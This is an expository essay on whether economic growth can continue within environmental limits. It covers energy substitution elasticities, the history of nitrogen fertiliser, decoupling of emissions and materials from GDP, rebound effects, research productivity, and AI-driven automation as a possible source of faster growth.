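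The model does offer an explanation for the past rise in oil use. In the growth models of 1974, use of a finite resource typically falls every year from the start. In the model of the world economy, machines are scarce at first and oil is plentiful, so oil use rises for 46 years as people build more machines, then declines. Hassler and colleagues chose the starting values partly for illustration, so the result shows only that rising use is compatible with a finite stock.

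They also added a renewable source of energy that needs land. Because land is fixed, doubling the supply of renewable energy quadruples its total cost. Over the long run, energy use then grows half as fast as output. If output grows by 2% a year, v has to rise by only 1% a year, which is close to its recent pace worldwide. But energy use also grows by 1% a year indefinitely, so the problem becomes waste heat instead of a shrinking stock.

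### The cost of a slow response

In Casey's model, as in that of Hassler and colleagues, each machine needs a fixed amount of energy once it is built, but designers can make the next one more efficient, and σ is 1 in the long run. Many climate models instead use the Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is 1 immediately. Economists had defended this shortcut by arguing that the long run is what matters for the climate.

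Casey tested the shortcut by applying the same energy taxes to a Cobb-Douglas model and a model with slow substitution. The taxes were large enough to cut American energy use by 40% between 2005 and 2055 in the Cobb-Douglas model. In the model with slow substitution, they missed that target by 15 percentage points and cost consumers twice as much, and total energy use over the next century was 24% higher than in the Cobb-Douglas model. The published version, Casey (2024), confirms that the Cobb-Douglas function overstates how much a given path of taxes reduces total energy use. Even if σ is high in the long run, damage can therefore build up while people replace their machines.

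The published version also reports that a sudden improvement in energy efficiency makes further research on saving energy less rewarding, so energy use ends up higher in the long run than it would have been without the improvement. Ongoing subsidies for such research do reduce long-run energy use, because they change the incentive permanently.

Casey disagrees with Hassler and colleagues about supply. In Casey's 2018 model, energy never runs out but becomes more expensive to extract, and people use more of it every year unless governments intervene. Casey argues that this fits the historical record better than a finite stock does. Casey (2017), an earlier draft, also considered non-renewable resources and was more optimistic about sustaining growth than previous work. Much the same evidence on substitution is therefore consistent with both falling and rising energy use in the future, because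 it shows how people respond to scarcity but not how scarce energy will become.

### What the wider literature finds

*Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand* (Koetse, de Groot and Florax, 2006) is a meta-analysis that combines many studies' estimates of substitution between capital and energy in developed countries. It found that the studies had measured two different things under similar names.

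Suppose the price of energy rises by 10%, and firms respond by using 5% less energy and 1% more capital. The ratio of capital to energy rises by about 6%, so the elasticity of substitution is 0.6. The *cross-price elasticity*, which measures only the change in capital, is 0.1. If firms had instead used 1% less capital, the elasticity of substitution would be 0.4 and the cross-price elasticity −0.1. Economists could then call capital and energy substitutes based on the first measure, or complements based on the second.

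| Measure | Number of estimates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 156, from 21 studies | 0 to about 4 |
| Cross-price elasticity | 155, from 20 studies | −1 to 1, with about 35% below zero |

Many of the substitution estimates were above 1. After adjusting for differences between the studies, Koetse and colleagues found that higher energy prices had no clear effect on the demand for capital in the short or medium run, but did raise it in the long run. (They left out elasticities of substitution that were significantly negative, which theory rules out, so their sample may lean slightly towards easy substitution.)

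The published version, Koetse, de Groot and Florax (2008), found large technical possibilities for substitution, especially in North America in the long run. The average elasticity of substitution was about 0.22 in its base case for time series, which follow the same economy from year to year, and about 0.59 for panel data, which follow several economies or industries. Studies of substitution between fuels show a similar pattern. In *Interfuel Substitution*, a meta-analysis of 47 studies, comparisons across places generally gave the largest estimates, and time series mostly gave much smaller ones. Substitution also appeared harder in whole economies than in individual industries.

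Economists often treat comparisons across places as long-run estimates, which is reasonable because prices there may have differed for decades. But such comparisons can exaggerate how far the whole world could replace resources. If expensive electricity drives aluminium smelters from one country to another, the first country appears to have replaced energy with other inputs, but the world still uses the same energy to make the same aluminium. The lower figures for whole economies are therefore more relevant to a global limit.

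These estimates measure responses to prices that doubled or tripled for some years, at levels of use not far from today's. They are weak evidence about extreme scarcity, since none comes from an economy that had to run on a hundredth of its usual energy.

### Nitrogen from rock and from air

For fertiliser, past behaviour would have been too pessimistic a guide. Crops need nitrogen in a form they can absorb, and until the twentieth century farmers got it from manure, crops such as clover, and a few natural deposits. Peru began exporting guano, or dried seabird droppings, in the 1840s. It shipped roughly 12 million tonnes in four decades, by which time the best deposits were gone. Farmers turned to sodium nitrate from the Chilean desert. By 1913 Chile was exporting about 2.5 million tonnes a year, containing some 400,000 tonnes of nitrogen.

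In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the nitrate would run out within decades and that wheat harvests would then fall short. Higher prices could have led farmers to spread fertiliser more carefully, but machinery cannot replace the nitrogen that wheat needs. An economist estimating σ from the farms of the time would probably have found a low value.

Crookes saw that the solution was to use nitrogen from the air, which is 78% nitrogen but in a form that crops cannot use. In 1909 Fritz Haber combined it with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, scaled up the process, and the first plant opened in 1913 with a capacity of about 30 tonnes a day. The world now makes ammonia containing around 150 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, over 300 times as much nitrogen as Chile exported in 1913.

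Knowledge and equipment replaced a scarce mineral here by giving farmers access to a far larger source of nitrogen. They did not replace nitrogen itself, since a tonne of wheat still needs about as much as before. Using the larger source also requires other resources. Each tonne of ammonia contains about 176 kilograms of hydrogen, which manufacturers first made from coal and now make mostly from natural gas. The best gas-fired plants use about 28 gigajoules of energy per tonne of ammonia, compared with more than 100 in the early plants and a theoretical minimum of about 21. Ammonia production accounts for about 2% of the world's final energy use.

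Fertiliser that runs off fields also feeds algae that strip rivers and coastal waters of oxygen, and soil microbes turn some of it into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. Guano had also supplied phosphorus, which no other element can replace in living cells and which farmers still have to get largely from mined rock.

Many replacements exchange a scarce material for a common one plus energy, as when miners turn to poorer ore. Estimates of how far other inputs can replace energy therefore matter more than those for any single metal, because people use energy to get round other shortages. A replacement can also ease a shortage of one material while adding to the pressure on the climate or rivers.

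### Nature without owners or prices

*Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*, a 2019 review by François Cohen, Cameron Hepburn and Alexander Teytelboym, examines whether other inputs can replace *natural capital*, the stock of forests, soils, minerals and other parts of nature that people draw on. Economists disagree about this. Groom and Turk explain that much of environmental economics has assumed *weak sustainability*, the view that enough machinery and skill can make up for lost nature. The opposing view, *strong sustainability*, is that people have to preserve at least some natural capital because nothing else can do what it does.

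The method used for energy is hard to apply here because it tracks how firms respond to price changes, and nobody charges firms for a stable climate or wild bees. Economists can instead ask people what they would pay to protect nature. Moritz Drupp and colleagues pooled 749 survey results and found that willingness to pay rises by about 0.78% when income rises by 1%. In a simple model with a fixed supply of natural services, σ is 1 divided by that figure, or about 1.3. This suggests that other goods can replace nature moderately easily, but only as a source of enjoyment. A richer person may accept a better concert hall in place of a view of the woods, but economists cannot infer from that choice whether crops would survive without the woods.

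The lack of a price affects the remedy as well as the measurement. Energy-saving research took off because firms had to pay more for energy, but damage to the climate does not by itself give them the same reason to pay for research. Hassler and colleagues' textbook chapter *Sustainability* limits its optimistic account to resources that somebody owns, which leaves out the climate.

The functions of a climate or an ecosystem are also harder to replace than those of a metal. A cable maker can switch from copper to aluminium on its own, and the unused copper stays in the ground for later use. Pollination is harder to replace than copper. Growers in parts of Sichuan, China, pollinate pear trees by hand, which is possible for a valuable fruit but hardly for every wild plant that feeds birds and insects. A stable climate supports harvests, coasts, water supplies and forests at once, and no firm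 can buy a replacement for its own use.

Combining all of nature into one total can hide such differences. Groom and Turk give the example of a eucalyptus plantation in a wetland. The trees increase the amount of plant matter that grows each year, which is the Dasgupta Review's main measure of what nature produces. By that measure they more than replace the wetland, even though it loses most of its other services.

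Groom and Turk also note the Review's point that abrupt changes in ecosystems largely invalidate reasoning from small changes. Suppose a forest of 100 square kilometres keeps a valley's rainfall steady as long as at least 40 remain. An economist who studied the clearing of the first 50 might correctly find that a water-treatment plant and some flood walls had replaced everything the valley lost. But the economist could not predict from that estimate that clearing another 20 would disrupt the rainfall.

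## Material, energy and emissions accounts

Elasticities describe how people respond when one input becomes expensive. Accounts of materials, energy and emissions record the combined result of these responses and all other changes in the economy. They come closest to directly measuring value per unit of throughput (v), but they mostly cover only the past 50 to 75 years.

### How offshoring flatters a country

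A *territorial* account assigns carbon dioxide to the country where it enters the air. A *consumption-based* account assigns it to the country whose people finally use the goods, so

consumption-based emissions = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + foreign emissions from making imports.

Suppose a country emits 100 units, 20 of them to make exports, and the production of its imports emits 30 units abroad. Its consumption-based emissions are 110. It then closes a steelworks that emitted 10 units and buys the same steel from a foreign plant that emits 15. Its territorial emissions fall to 90, but its consumption-based emissions rise to 115 and global emissions rise by 5.

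Materials raise the same problem. *Domestic material consumption* is the weight of everything a country extracts, plus its imports and minus its exports. A country that mines copper ore containing 0.5% metal has to dig up 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper. If it imports the refined metal instead, its domestic material consumption falls from 200 tonnes to one. The *material footprint* avoids this by counting the raw materials extracted anywhere in the world to make what a country's people buy, so it stays at 200 tonnes.

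In *The material footprint of nations*, Wiedmann and colleagues (2015) calculated material footprints for 186 countries from 1990 to 2008. The footprints of several rich economies grew about as fast as their GDP, although these economies seemed to get steadily more GDP from each tonne when measured by domestic material consumption. Across countries, a 10% higher GDP went with a footprint about 6% larger. This is relative decoupling, with v (here, GDP per tonne of footprint) only about 4% higher when GDP is 10% higher.

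Consumption-based accounts also have weaknesses. They rely on tables of trade between industries, which group together different products, such as cheap and expensive steel, and they appear a year or two later than territorial figures. For the world as a whole, however, the two kinds of account must give the same total, because every export is another country's import. Offshoring can therefore distort a list of successful countries without affecting the world figures, which are the relevant ones for the finite-world argument.

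### World growth split into throughput and value

The world's use of materials has risen from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 106 billion, according to the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*. *World resource extraction could surge 60% by 2060, UN warns* (2024), a news report on the study, puts the average growth at more than 2.3% a year. By Dasgupta's figures, world GDP grew by 3.4% a year between 1970 and 2019.

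The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) reports that energy demand rose sixfold over the 75 years it covers, while the world economy grew 14-fold. Since 1970, energy use has roughly tripled, growing about 2% a year. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement have grown more unevenly. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) puts their growth at 3.1% a year in the 1970s, 1.5% in the 1980s, 1.0% in the 1990s, 2.8% in the 2000s and 1.2% in the 2010s. The table's figures for 2025 come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) review *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

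| Flow and period | Growth of output | Growth of throughput | Growth of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, since 1970 | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Energy, past 75 years | 3.6% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Fossil CO2, 1970–2019 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Energy, 2025 | 3.1% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Energy-related CO2, 2025 | 3.1% | 0.4% | 2.7% |

About two-thirds of the world's long-run growth therefore corresponds to growth in material and energy use, and about one-third to growth in v. This is relative decoupling, which Murphy's rounder figures also show. The split is an accounting result, so it doesn't show how much output would have grown if throughput had stayed flat.

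A single year is weak evidence about a trend. The Energy Institute found that energy supply rose by 1.7% in 2025 and energy-related emissions by 1.1%, while the IEA's figures were 1.3% and 0.4%. On the Energy Institute's figures, v rose by only 1.4% for energy and 2.0% for carbon dioxide. The pace also varies between years. By the IEA's measure, the energy used per unit of world output fell by nearly 2% a year from 2010 to 2019 and by about 1.3% a year from 2019 to 2024.

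Carbon dioxide emissions have decoupled from output fastest because people can cut both the energy used per unit of output and the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy. In 2025, the first fell by about 1.8% and the second by about 0.9% as cleaner sources supplied a larger share of energy. Together these offset most of the 3.1% growth in output. An economy run entirely on sunlight and wind could emit almost no carbon dioxide from energy, so value per tonne emitted could rise without limit even if value per joule had a ceiling. Falling emissions are therefore weak evidence that GDP can grow without more energy.

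Global carbon dioxide emissions may be close to a peak. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% this year to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the Iran conflict cut oil use. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a projected range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, and fires and forest damage are likely to push total emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes anyway. The ten-year trend is more informative than this dip. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year in the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the increase in emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. Their contribution would have to grow by about half to offset all of it.

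The International Resource Panel reports that output per tonne of material has grown much more slowly than output per unit of energy or emissions, and that material extraction could rise by another 60% between 2020 and 2060. Extraction would then still grow by about 1.2% a year, half the rate since 1970.

Tonnage is also a crude measure of harm. About half the total is sand, gravel and other minerals used mostly for building, but the Panel attributes over 90% of biodiversity loss and water stress to growing and harvesting plants. A country could cut its tonnage by building fewer roads and still do more damage by clearing a forest for cattle.

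### Countries that grow while emissions fall

*10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), by the British think tank ECIU, classifies 113 countries that produce over 97% of world GDP. It compares each country's emissions and GDP in the first and last years of a period.

Between 2015 and 2023, 43 countries achieved absolute decoupling, meaning their emissions fell while their GDP grew. Another 40 achieved relative decoupling, meaning their emissions grew more slowly than their GDP. In the decade before the Paris climate agreement, the numbers were 32 and 35. The 43 countries account for 46.3% of world GDP and 36.1% of emissions. Green explains in *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* that the figures are consumption-based, so these countries did not cut their emissions simply by moving factories abroad.

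CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports a similar rise. Forty economies significantly reduced fossil emissions while growing in 2016–2025, compared with 22 in the previous decade. The 40 economies produce 26% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide.

Offshoring does matter for some countries. *Evidence of decoupling consumption-based CO2 emissions from economic growth* examined 116 countries in 2015–2018 and found that 32 achieved absolute decoupling by territorial emissions and 23 by consumption-based emissions, but only 14 by both. More than half of the countries that decoupled on the territorial measure therefore did not on the consumption-based one. The result is firmer over a longer period, since The Breakthrough Institute, which favours technological solutions to environmental problems, counts 32 countries that have decoupled by both measures since 2005. Ritchie (2021), in *A number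 of countries have decoupled economic growth from energy use*, finds that some countries have even grown while using less energy, after allowing for offshoring. Falling energy use is more relevant to v than falling emissions, because it cannot come from simply replacing coal with wind.

Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) systematically reviewed 835 studies, the broadest survey of this research. They found that relative decoupling was common for materials and emissions, but long-run absolute decoupling was rare. Some rich countries had recently achieved absolute decoupling for carbon dioxide, though the results were weaker on consumption-based accounts. Haberl and colleagues concluded that decoupling at past rates could not deliver large, rapid cuts in resource use and emissions. The newer counts update their finding that absolute decoupling is rare, at least for carbon dioxide, but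 do much less to change their conclusion about speed, because a country whose emissions fall by 1% over a decade counts as much as one that halves them.

In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) identified 11 high-income countries whose consumption-based emissions fell between 2013 and 2019 while GDP grew. At the rates achieved, those countries would on average need more than 220 years to cut emissions by 95%, and would emit 27 times their fair share of the carbon that the world could still release while limiting warming to 1.5°C. To stay within that share while their economies grew, they would have had to decouple emissions from GDP about ten times as fast by 2025.

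Cutting emissions by 95% in 220 years requires a fall of about 1.4% a year. Friedlingstein and colleagues found that the European Union's territorial emissions fell faster, by 2.5% a year from 2015 to 2024, but even at that rate a 95% cut would take about 118 years. The conclusion that rich countries are moving too slowly for 1.5°C is therefore robust. The factor of ten is less robust because it depends on dividing the remaining carbon by population, which leaves rich countries with a small allowance compared with their current emissions. That division is a defensible view of fairness, but emissions data cannot establish that it is the right one.

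### Rebound

When a machine becomes more efficient, using it becomes cheaper, and people use it more. *Rebound* is the share of the expected saving that is lost this way. Suppose a driver uses 100 litres of fuel a month and buys a car that needs half as much per kilometre. The driver should save 50 litres, but drives 20% more because driving is cheaper, and so uses 60 litres instead of 50. The extra 10 litres are 20% of the expected saving, so the rebound is 20%. The driver may also spend the money saved on a flight, which uses more fuel.

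Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies of rebound across whole economies and concluded that it may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. With a rebound of 50%, efficiency improvements that would otherwise cut energy use by 2% a year would cut it by only 1%. Such estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe the same economy without the improvements.

Demand can grow much faster than efficiency, as it has for lighting. Since 1800, light use per person in Britain has grown about ten times as much as the efficiency of lamps, so energy use per person for lighting must have risen about tenfold. Higher incomes explain part of this increase, so not all of it is rebound.

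Rebound is a strong objection to relying on efficiency alone to meet environmental targets, but it does not show that v has a ceiling. If a government capped the country's fuel use, drivers with more efficient cars could travel further but could not, as a group, burn more fuel. The improvement would then raise output instead of throughput. The world figures for v need no adjustment for rebound, because recorded energy and material use already includes it.

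### How fast v would have to rise

Dasgupta asks how quickly α, his measure of how efficiently people turn nature's goods and services into GDP, would have to rise for humanity to stop running down the biosphere by 2030. Overshoot is the ratio of humanity's demand to what nature can renew each year (G), so it equals GDP divided by α and by G. Rearranging this in terms of growth rates gives

growth of α = growth of GDP − growth of overshoot − growth of G.

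| Growth per year | Recent past | Balance by 2030, GDP keeps growing | Balance by 2030, GDP stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 3.4% | 3.4% | 0 |
| Overshoot | 1.1% | −5.4% | −5.4% |
| Nature's regeneration (G) | −1.2% | −1.2% | −0.1% |
| Efficiency (α) | 3.5% | 10.0% | 5.5% |

The rate Dasgupta gives for 1992–2014 is much too slow in both cases. Even with no GDP growth and drastic action to protect nature, efficiency would have to rise more than 1.5 times as fast as it did in that period.

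These rates rest on rough assumptions. Nobody measured α, which is the value that makes the other figures consistent. The figures for the growth of GDP and overshoot cover about five decades from 1970, while that for the decline of nature covers 1992–2014. Dasgupta derives that decline from an estimated 40% fall in the value of natural capital per person, assuming that regeneration falls in proportion. But the estimate includes fossil fuels and minerals, and burning coal reduces natural capital without slowing forest growth, except through its effect on the climate.

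The assumption about G also has a perverse effect, since a faster decline of nature makes past progress in efficiency look better. If G had stayed constant, α would have risen by only 2.3% a year, but the required rate would also fall, from 10.0% to 8.8%. The gap between past and required efficiency growth would stay at 6.5 points, so this problem does not undermine Dasgupta's conclusion that efficiency was rising far too slowly for 2030.

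How much GDP can grow depends on the deadline for ending overshoot. Spreading the adjustment over 30 years, from 2020 to 2050, would require overshoot to fall by only about 1.8% a year. If people also limited the decline of nature to 0.1% a year, efficiency growth of 3.5% a year would leave room for GDP to grow by 1.6% a year. But a later deadline prolongs overshoot, and Dasgupta's warning about thresholds in ecosystems is a reason not to rely on one.

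We can do a similar calculation for carbon dioxide, with better data. CSIRO gives the amounts the world can still emit before it reaches various levels of warming. If emissions start at 43.3 billion tonnes a year and fall by the same percentage every year, their total over all time is 43.3 billion tonnes divided by that percentage. The table shows the annual cuts needed to stay within each amount, and how fast output per tonne of carbon dioxide would have to rise.

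| Warming limit | Remaining CO2, billion tonnes | Cut in emissions per year | Growth of v if output grows 3% a year | Growth of v if output stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1,035 | 4.2% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 8.5% | 12.6% | 9.3% |
| 1.5°C | 150 | 29% | 45% | 41% |

In the past decade, output grew by about 3% a year and total emissions by 0.3%, so output per unit of emissions, v, rose by about 2.7% a year. That rate is too slow to meet any of these limits, even with no growth in output. If v kept rising at 2.7%, output would have to shrink by about 1.6% a year to keep warming to 2°C. Ending growth would make the 2°C limit considerably easier to meet, but most of the emissions cuts would still have to come from cleaner energy and better land use. The growth rate hardly matters for the 1.5°C limit, because almost none of its emissions budget is left.

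### Green growth and post-growth

In *Is Green Growth Possible?* (2020), growth critics Jason Hickel and Giorgos Kallis drew on this record and found no evidence that the world economy could keep growing while total resource use fell. They accepted that emissions could fall as GDP grew, but thought them highly unlikely to fall fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C. Tim Jackson reached a similar conclusion using the Ehrlich equation. These critics generally propose that rich countries stop pursuing growth, or deliberately use less, so that efficiency gains reduce throughput instead of making room for more output.

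Supporters of green growth reply that the record shows what happened when pollution was mostly free. According to the World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025*, carbon taxes and trading schemes covered only about 28% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Dasgupta provides some of the best evidence for this reply, though he is a critic of endless growth. He attributes the slow progress on carbon to low investment in clean energy and governments' failure to cooperate, and notes that fishing technology advanced rapidly because fish from the open ocean were free. The Breakthrough Institute similarly sees the link between emissions and economic activity as a result of how people currently produce energy rather than a law.

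The reply is persuasive about carbon dioxide, since clean sources exist and have become much cheaper. Past rates of decoupling are therefore a poor forecast of what stronger policy could achieve, and faster progress may be possible. But the reply doesn't show that governments will adopt such policies. The Breakthrough Institute also suggested that world emissions might have peaked in 2019, but the IEA recorded a new high in 2025.

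The critics of growth have the stronger argument on materials so far. No comparable substitute exists for building materials as a whole, and even the sweeping policy changes proposed by the International Resource Panel would reduce the projected growth in resource use by only a third. Countries may need less new material once they have built their roads and cities, so growth in tonnage could slow as poorer countries catch up. But those countries still have a great deal to build.

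Many critics of growth want poor countries to grow while rich ones shrink, but greater equality would not by itself relieve the pressure on nature. Dasgupta finds that a country's ecological footprint rises less than in proportion to its income, so moving income from rich countries to poor ones would increase the total. If footprints rise 6% for every 10% rise in income, as Wiedmann and colleagues found for materials, two equally populous countries with incomes of $10,000 and $40,000 a person would have a combined footprint about 5% larger if both had $25,000. That increase is small compared with the benefit of ending poverty.

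### Growth in principle

Green-growth and post-growth writers disagree about whether growth is compatible with environmental targets in this century. The accounts are directly relevant because the targets have dates, and meeting them would require v to rise at particular rates. Whether growth can continue in principle is a separate question, since growth might still be possible later if every climate target were missed, and it might eventually become impossible to raise v further even if they were all met.

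If energy use stopped growing today and v kept rising at its long-run rate of 1.1% a year, output would also grow by 1.1% a year. This is slower than the growth people are used to, but the simplest extrapolation of the record does not support the claim that output must stop growing when throughput does.

The extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. Some of the past rise in v may have depended on growing throughput, for example because new and more efficient power stations took energy and steel to build. Hein and Rudelle's fitted curve implies that v would stop rising if energy use did. But energy was cheap for most of this period, and American firms saved it much faster after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

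According to the Energy Institute's review, two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. Ending all that waste would at most triple the useful energy from each joule, enough for about a century of growth in v at 1.1% a year. Haberl and colleagues found that GDP had decoupled from primary energy largely through reductions in this waste. It had not decoupled in the same way from *useful exergy*, roughly the work that energy does after all the losses in engines, furnaces and lamps. This is the most serious evidence in the accounts for a ceiling on v, because the efficiency of energy conversion cannot exceed 100%.

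This does not show that a ceiling exists, because people had little need to get more value from the same amount of useful work while the supply of it kept growing. World energy use has fallen only briefly, mostly in recessions, so nobody has observed how the value produced per unit of useful work (v) changes when energy use stays flat for decades and people still want to get richer.

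## Ideas, population and AI as limits on growth

If energy use stops growing, people can keep getting richer only by finding more valuable things to do with the same energy. In modern growth theory, such discoveries are the source of all lasting growth in income per person. In Econlib's *Definitions and Basics*, the economist Paul Romer, a 2018 Nobel laureate, compares production to cooking. He writes that cooks who only made more of the same dishes would eventually run out of ingredients and suffer from the pollution, but that growth has come from better recipes.

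A recipe is non-rival, which means that any number of bakers can use it at once, unlike a bag of flour. If a country's population, ovens and flour all double, it makes twice as much bread for twice as many people, so nobody is better off. But if one baker finds a way to make bread worth twice as much from the same flour, all the others can copy it, however many there are, and income per person doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, while it depends on ore and farmland only through the amount per person.

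This matters for value per unit of throughput (v) because people can use an idea everywhere at once without using it up. But v can rise forever only if people keep finding new ideas that are valuable enough.

### Counting recipes

Romer expected no shortage of ideas. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, he counts the materials that chemists could make from four of the roughly 100 elements. There are 100 × 99 × 98 × 97, or about 94 million, ways to pick four elements in order, and about 3,500 ways to set their proportions using whole numbers from 1 to 10. Together these give about 330 billion recipes, but this method counts each recipe 24 times, once for each order of the same four elements. The correct figure is about 13.5 billion, and testing that many at 1,000 a day would still take about 37,000 years.

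Most mixtures are useless, so the number of possible recipes is a poor guide to their value. Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that growth may ultimately depend less on the number of possible new combinations than on people's capacity to develop them into something usable. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the growth theorist Charles Jones worked out what growth would then require. He started by observing that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe, and asked why the leading growth models made no use of this fact.

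In Jones's model, each recipe has a random value and people use the best one they have found. Suppose the values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so very good recipes are very rare. The best of N recipes is then worth about ln(N) + 0.58 on average. If a recipe can include or leave out each ingredient, n ingredients allow 2ⁿ recipes.

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Average value of the best one |
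|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 14.4 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 28.3 |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 56.0 |

Roughly doubling the value of the best recipe, from 7.5 to 14.4, takes a thousand times as many recipes, and the next doubling takes a million times as many. If laboratories doubled the number of recipes they had tested every decade, the best recipe's value would rise by 0.69 each decade, so its growth rate would fall towards zero. Jones showed that growth can still be steady if the number of ingredients grows exponentially and the number of recipes grows far faster. Economists had previously inferred from the slowdown that steady growth needed a distribution in which outstanding ideas are much more common.

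That condition is demanding because nobody can test 10²⁴ recipes one by one, so researchers would need theories good enough to rule out nearly all of them in advance. The result also fails if there is a best possible recipe. If values were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the best of 9 recipes would be worth 9 on average and the best of 999 would be worth 9.99, but more recipes could never take it past 10. Hanson's doubt about endlessly better virtual worlds amounts to a guess that the value of real ideas has a similar limit, and we can't check that guess by counting combinations.

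### The falling yield of research

Research productivity, the growth in technology that each researcher contributes, gives some indication of how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The growth rate of technology equals research productivity times the number of researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated both for a range of industries, products and firms, and found research effort rising and research productivity falling sharply.

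Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved every 13 years, according to a passage quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). The United States therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

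Trammell describes another possible reason for the decline in the national figure. If the variety of goods grows, researchers have to divide their efforts among more goods, and each one improves more slowly even if no single problem has become harder. This may explain part of the decline, but not the decline for Moore's law, which concerns a single product.

The decline looks less alarming in absolute terms. Doubling the transistors on a modern chip adds vastly more of them than it did in 1971, so a researcher who contributes less in percentage terms may still contribute more transistors. The economist Thomas Philippon finds that American productivity has risen by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. The pace changed only once in 130 years, around 1930. Constant increases can eventually take productivity past any given level, but the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

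### A shrinking supply of researchers

Rich countries have made up for harder problems by educating more people and putting more of them into research. Jones, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, concludes that these and other temporary gains have kept American growth well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years. These gains cannot continue indefinitely, since at most 100% of the population can do research. Once that limit is reached, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

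A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The Foundation for American Innovation gives 0.32 as Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the return on research. In a simple model, productivity then rises by about 25% each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. If that total doubles every 13 years, productivity grows by 1.7% a year, and all past research equals only about 19 years' work at today's level of effort. The table starts from there, with today's productivity set to 1.

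| Number of researchers | Productivity after 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5.3% a year | 5.5 | 24 million | Grows 1.7% a year |
| Grows 1% a year | 2.1 | 42 | Grows 0.3% a year |
| Stays constant | 1.8 | 3.6 | Keeps rising, ever more slowly |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.6 | 1.8 | Never passes 1.8 |

In the last row, all future research adds up to only 100 years' work at today's level. The same arithmetic lets a finite stock of oil last forever if people use 1% less each year. Jones reached the general result in a paper whose abstract appears in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. If the world's population shrinks as a result, standard models predict that "living standards stagnate for a population that vanishes".

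A shortage of researchers could therefore slow growth much more than a shortage of minerals. In this model, slowing growth in the number of researchers from 5.3% to 1% a year would eventually lower economic growth by about 1.4 percentage points, whereas Nordhaus estimated the total drag from resources, land and pollution at about 0.3 points a year. The comparison is rough, since it applies one estimate far beyond the data behind it. The slowdown would also take decades. Jones points to talent neglected so far, among women and in China and India, but finding those researchers can raise the total number only once.

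The third row also gives a better argument than the usual one that steady growth must end on a finite planet. A finite planet can support only so many people, and so only so many researchers. With that limit, productivity in this model has no ceiling, but its growth rate falls towards zero. The conclusion depends on the assumptions that ideas get harder to find and that people have to find them.

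Some economists think the model has had too much influence. Trammell said on the podcast Epoch After Hours that discussions of AI and growth had anchored on Jones's model, in which only a lack of research inputs holds technology back.

### Machines that build machines

According to Smith, Jones sees AI scientists as the only way to escape the limit on population. Computers can multiply much faster than people. If the total amount of research doubled every year instead of every 13 years, productivity in the simple model would grow by about 25% a year. Some discoveries would still take time, because a million researchers cannot finish a ten-year medical trial in a week.

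AI could also replace people in making goods. In an ordinary economy, building more machines brings diminishing returns, because there are only so many workers to operate them. Trammell considers what would happen if robots could do all work, including building robots. If K is the number of robots and each makes A robots' worth of output a year, then

output = A × K.

If people save a share s of output and build more robots with it, the number of robots and output both grow at rate s × A, where A is each robot's yearly output, measured in robots. If A is 1.2 and a quarter of output goes into new robots, growth is 30% a year, or 20% if a tenth of the robots wear out each year. Growth continues at that rate without any new ideas, and it speeds up if better technology raises A. Trammell notes that an octopus can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, which suggests that A could become very high.

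The Foundation for American Innovation objects that this result requires output to rise exactly in proportion to the number of machines. If output rises even slightly less, growth eventually fades. This is true, but the fading can take a long time. Suppose output rises with the number of machines to the power of 0.9, because a fixed input such as land has a weight of 0.1. Growth that starts at 30% a year then falls to 15% only after the number of machines has multiplied a thousandfold. The objection is therefore much stronger against endless growth than against a few decades of very fast growth, unless machines are a poor substitute for the fixed input.

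AI might not need to do every job for growth to speed up. In a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of them. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* warns that a harmless simplification in an economic model can become a serious one when economists apply the model to an economy unlike any in the data. That is a good reason to be cautious about all these figures, including the low ones.

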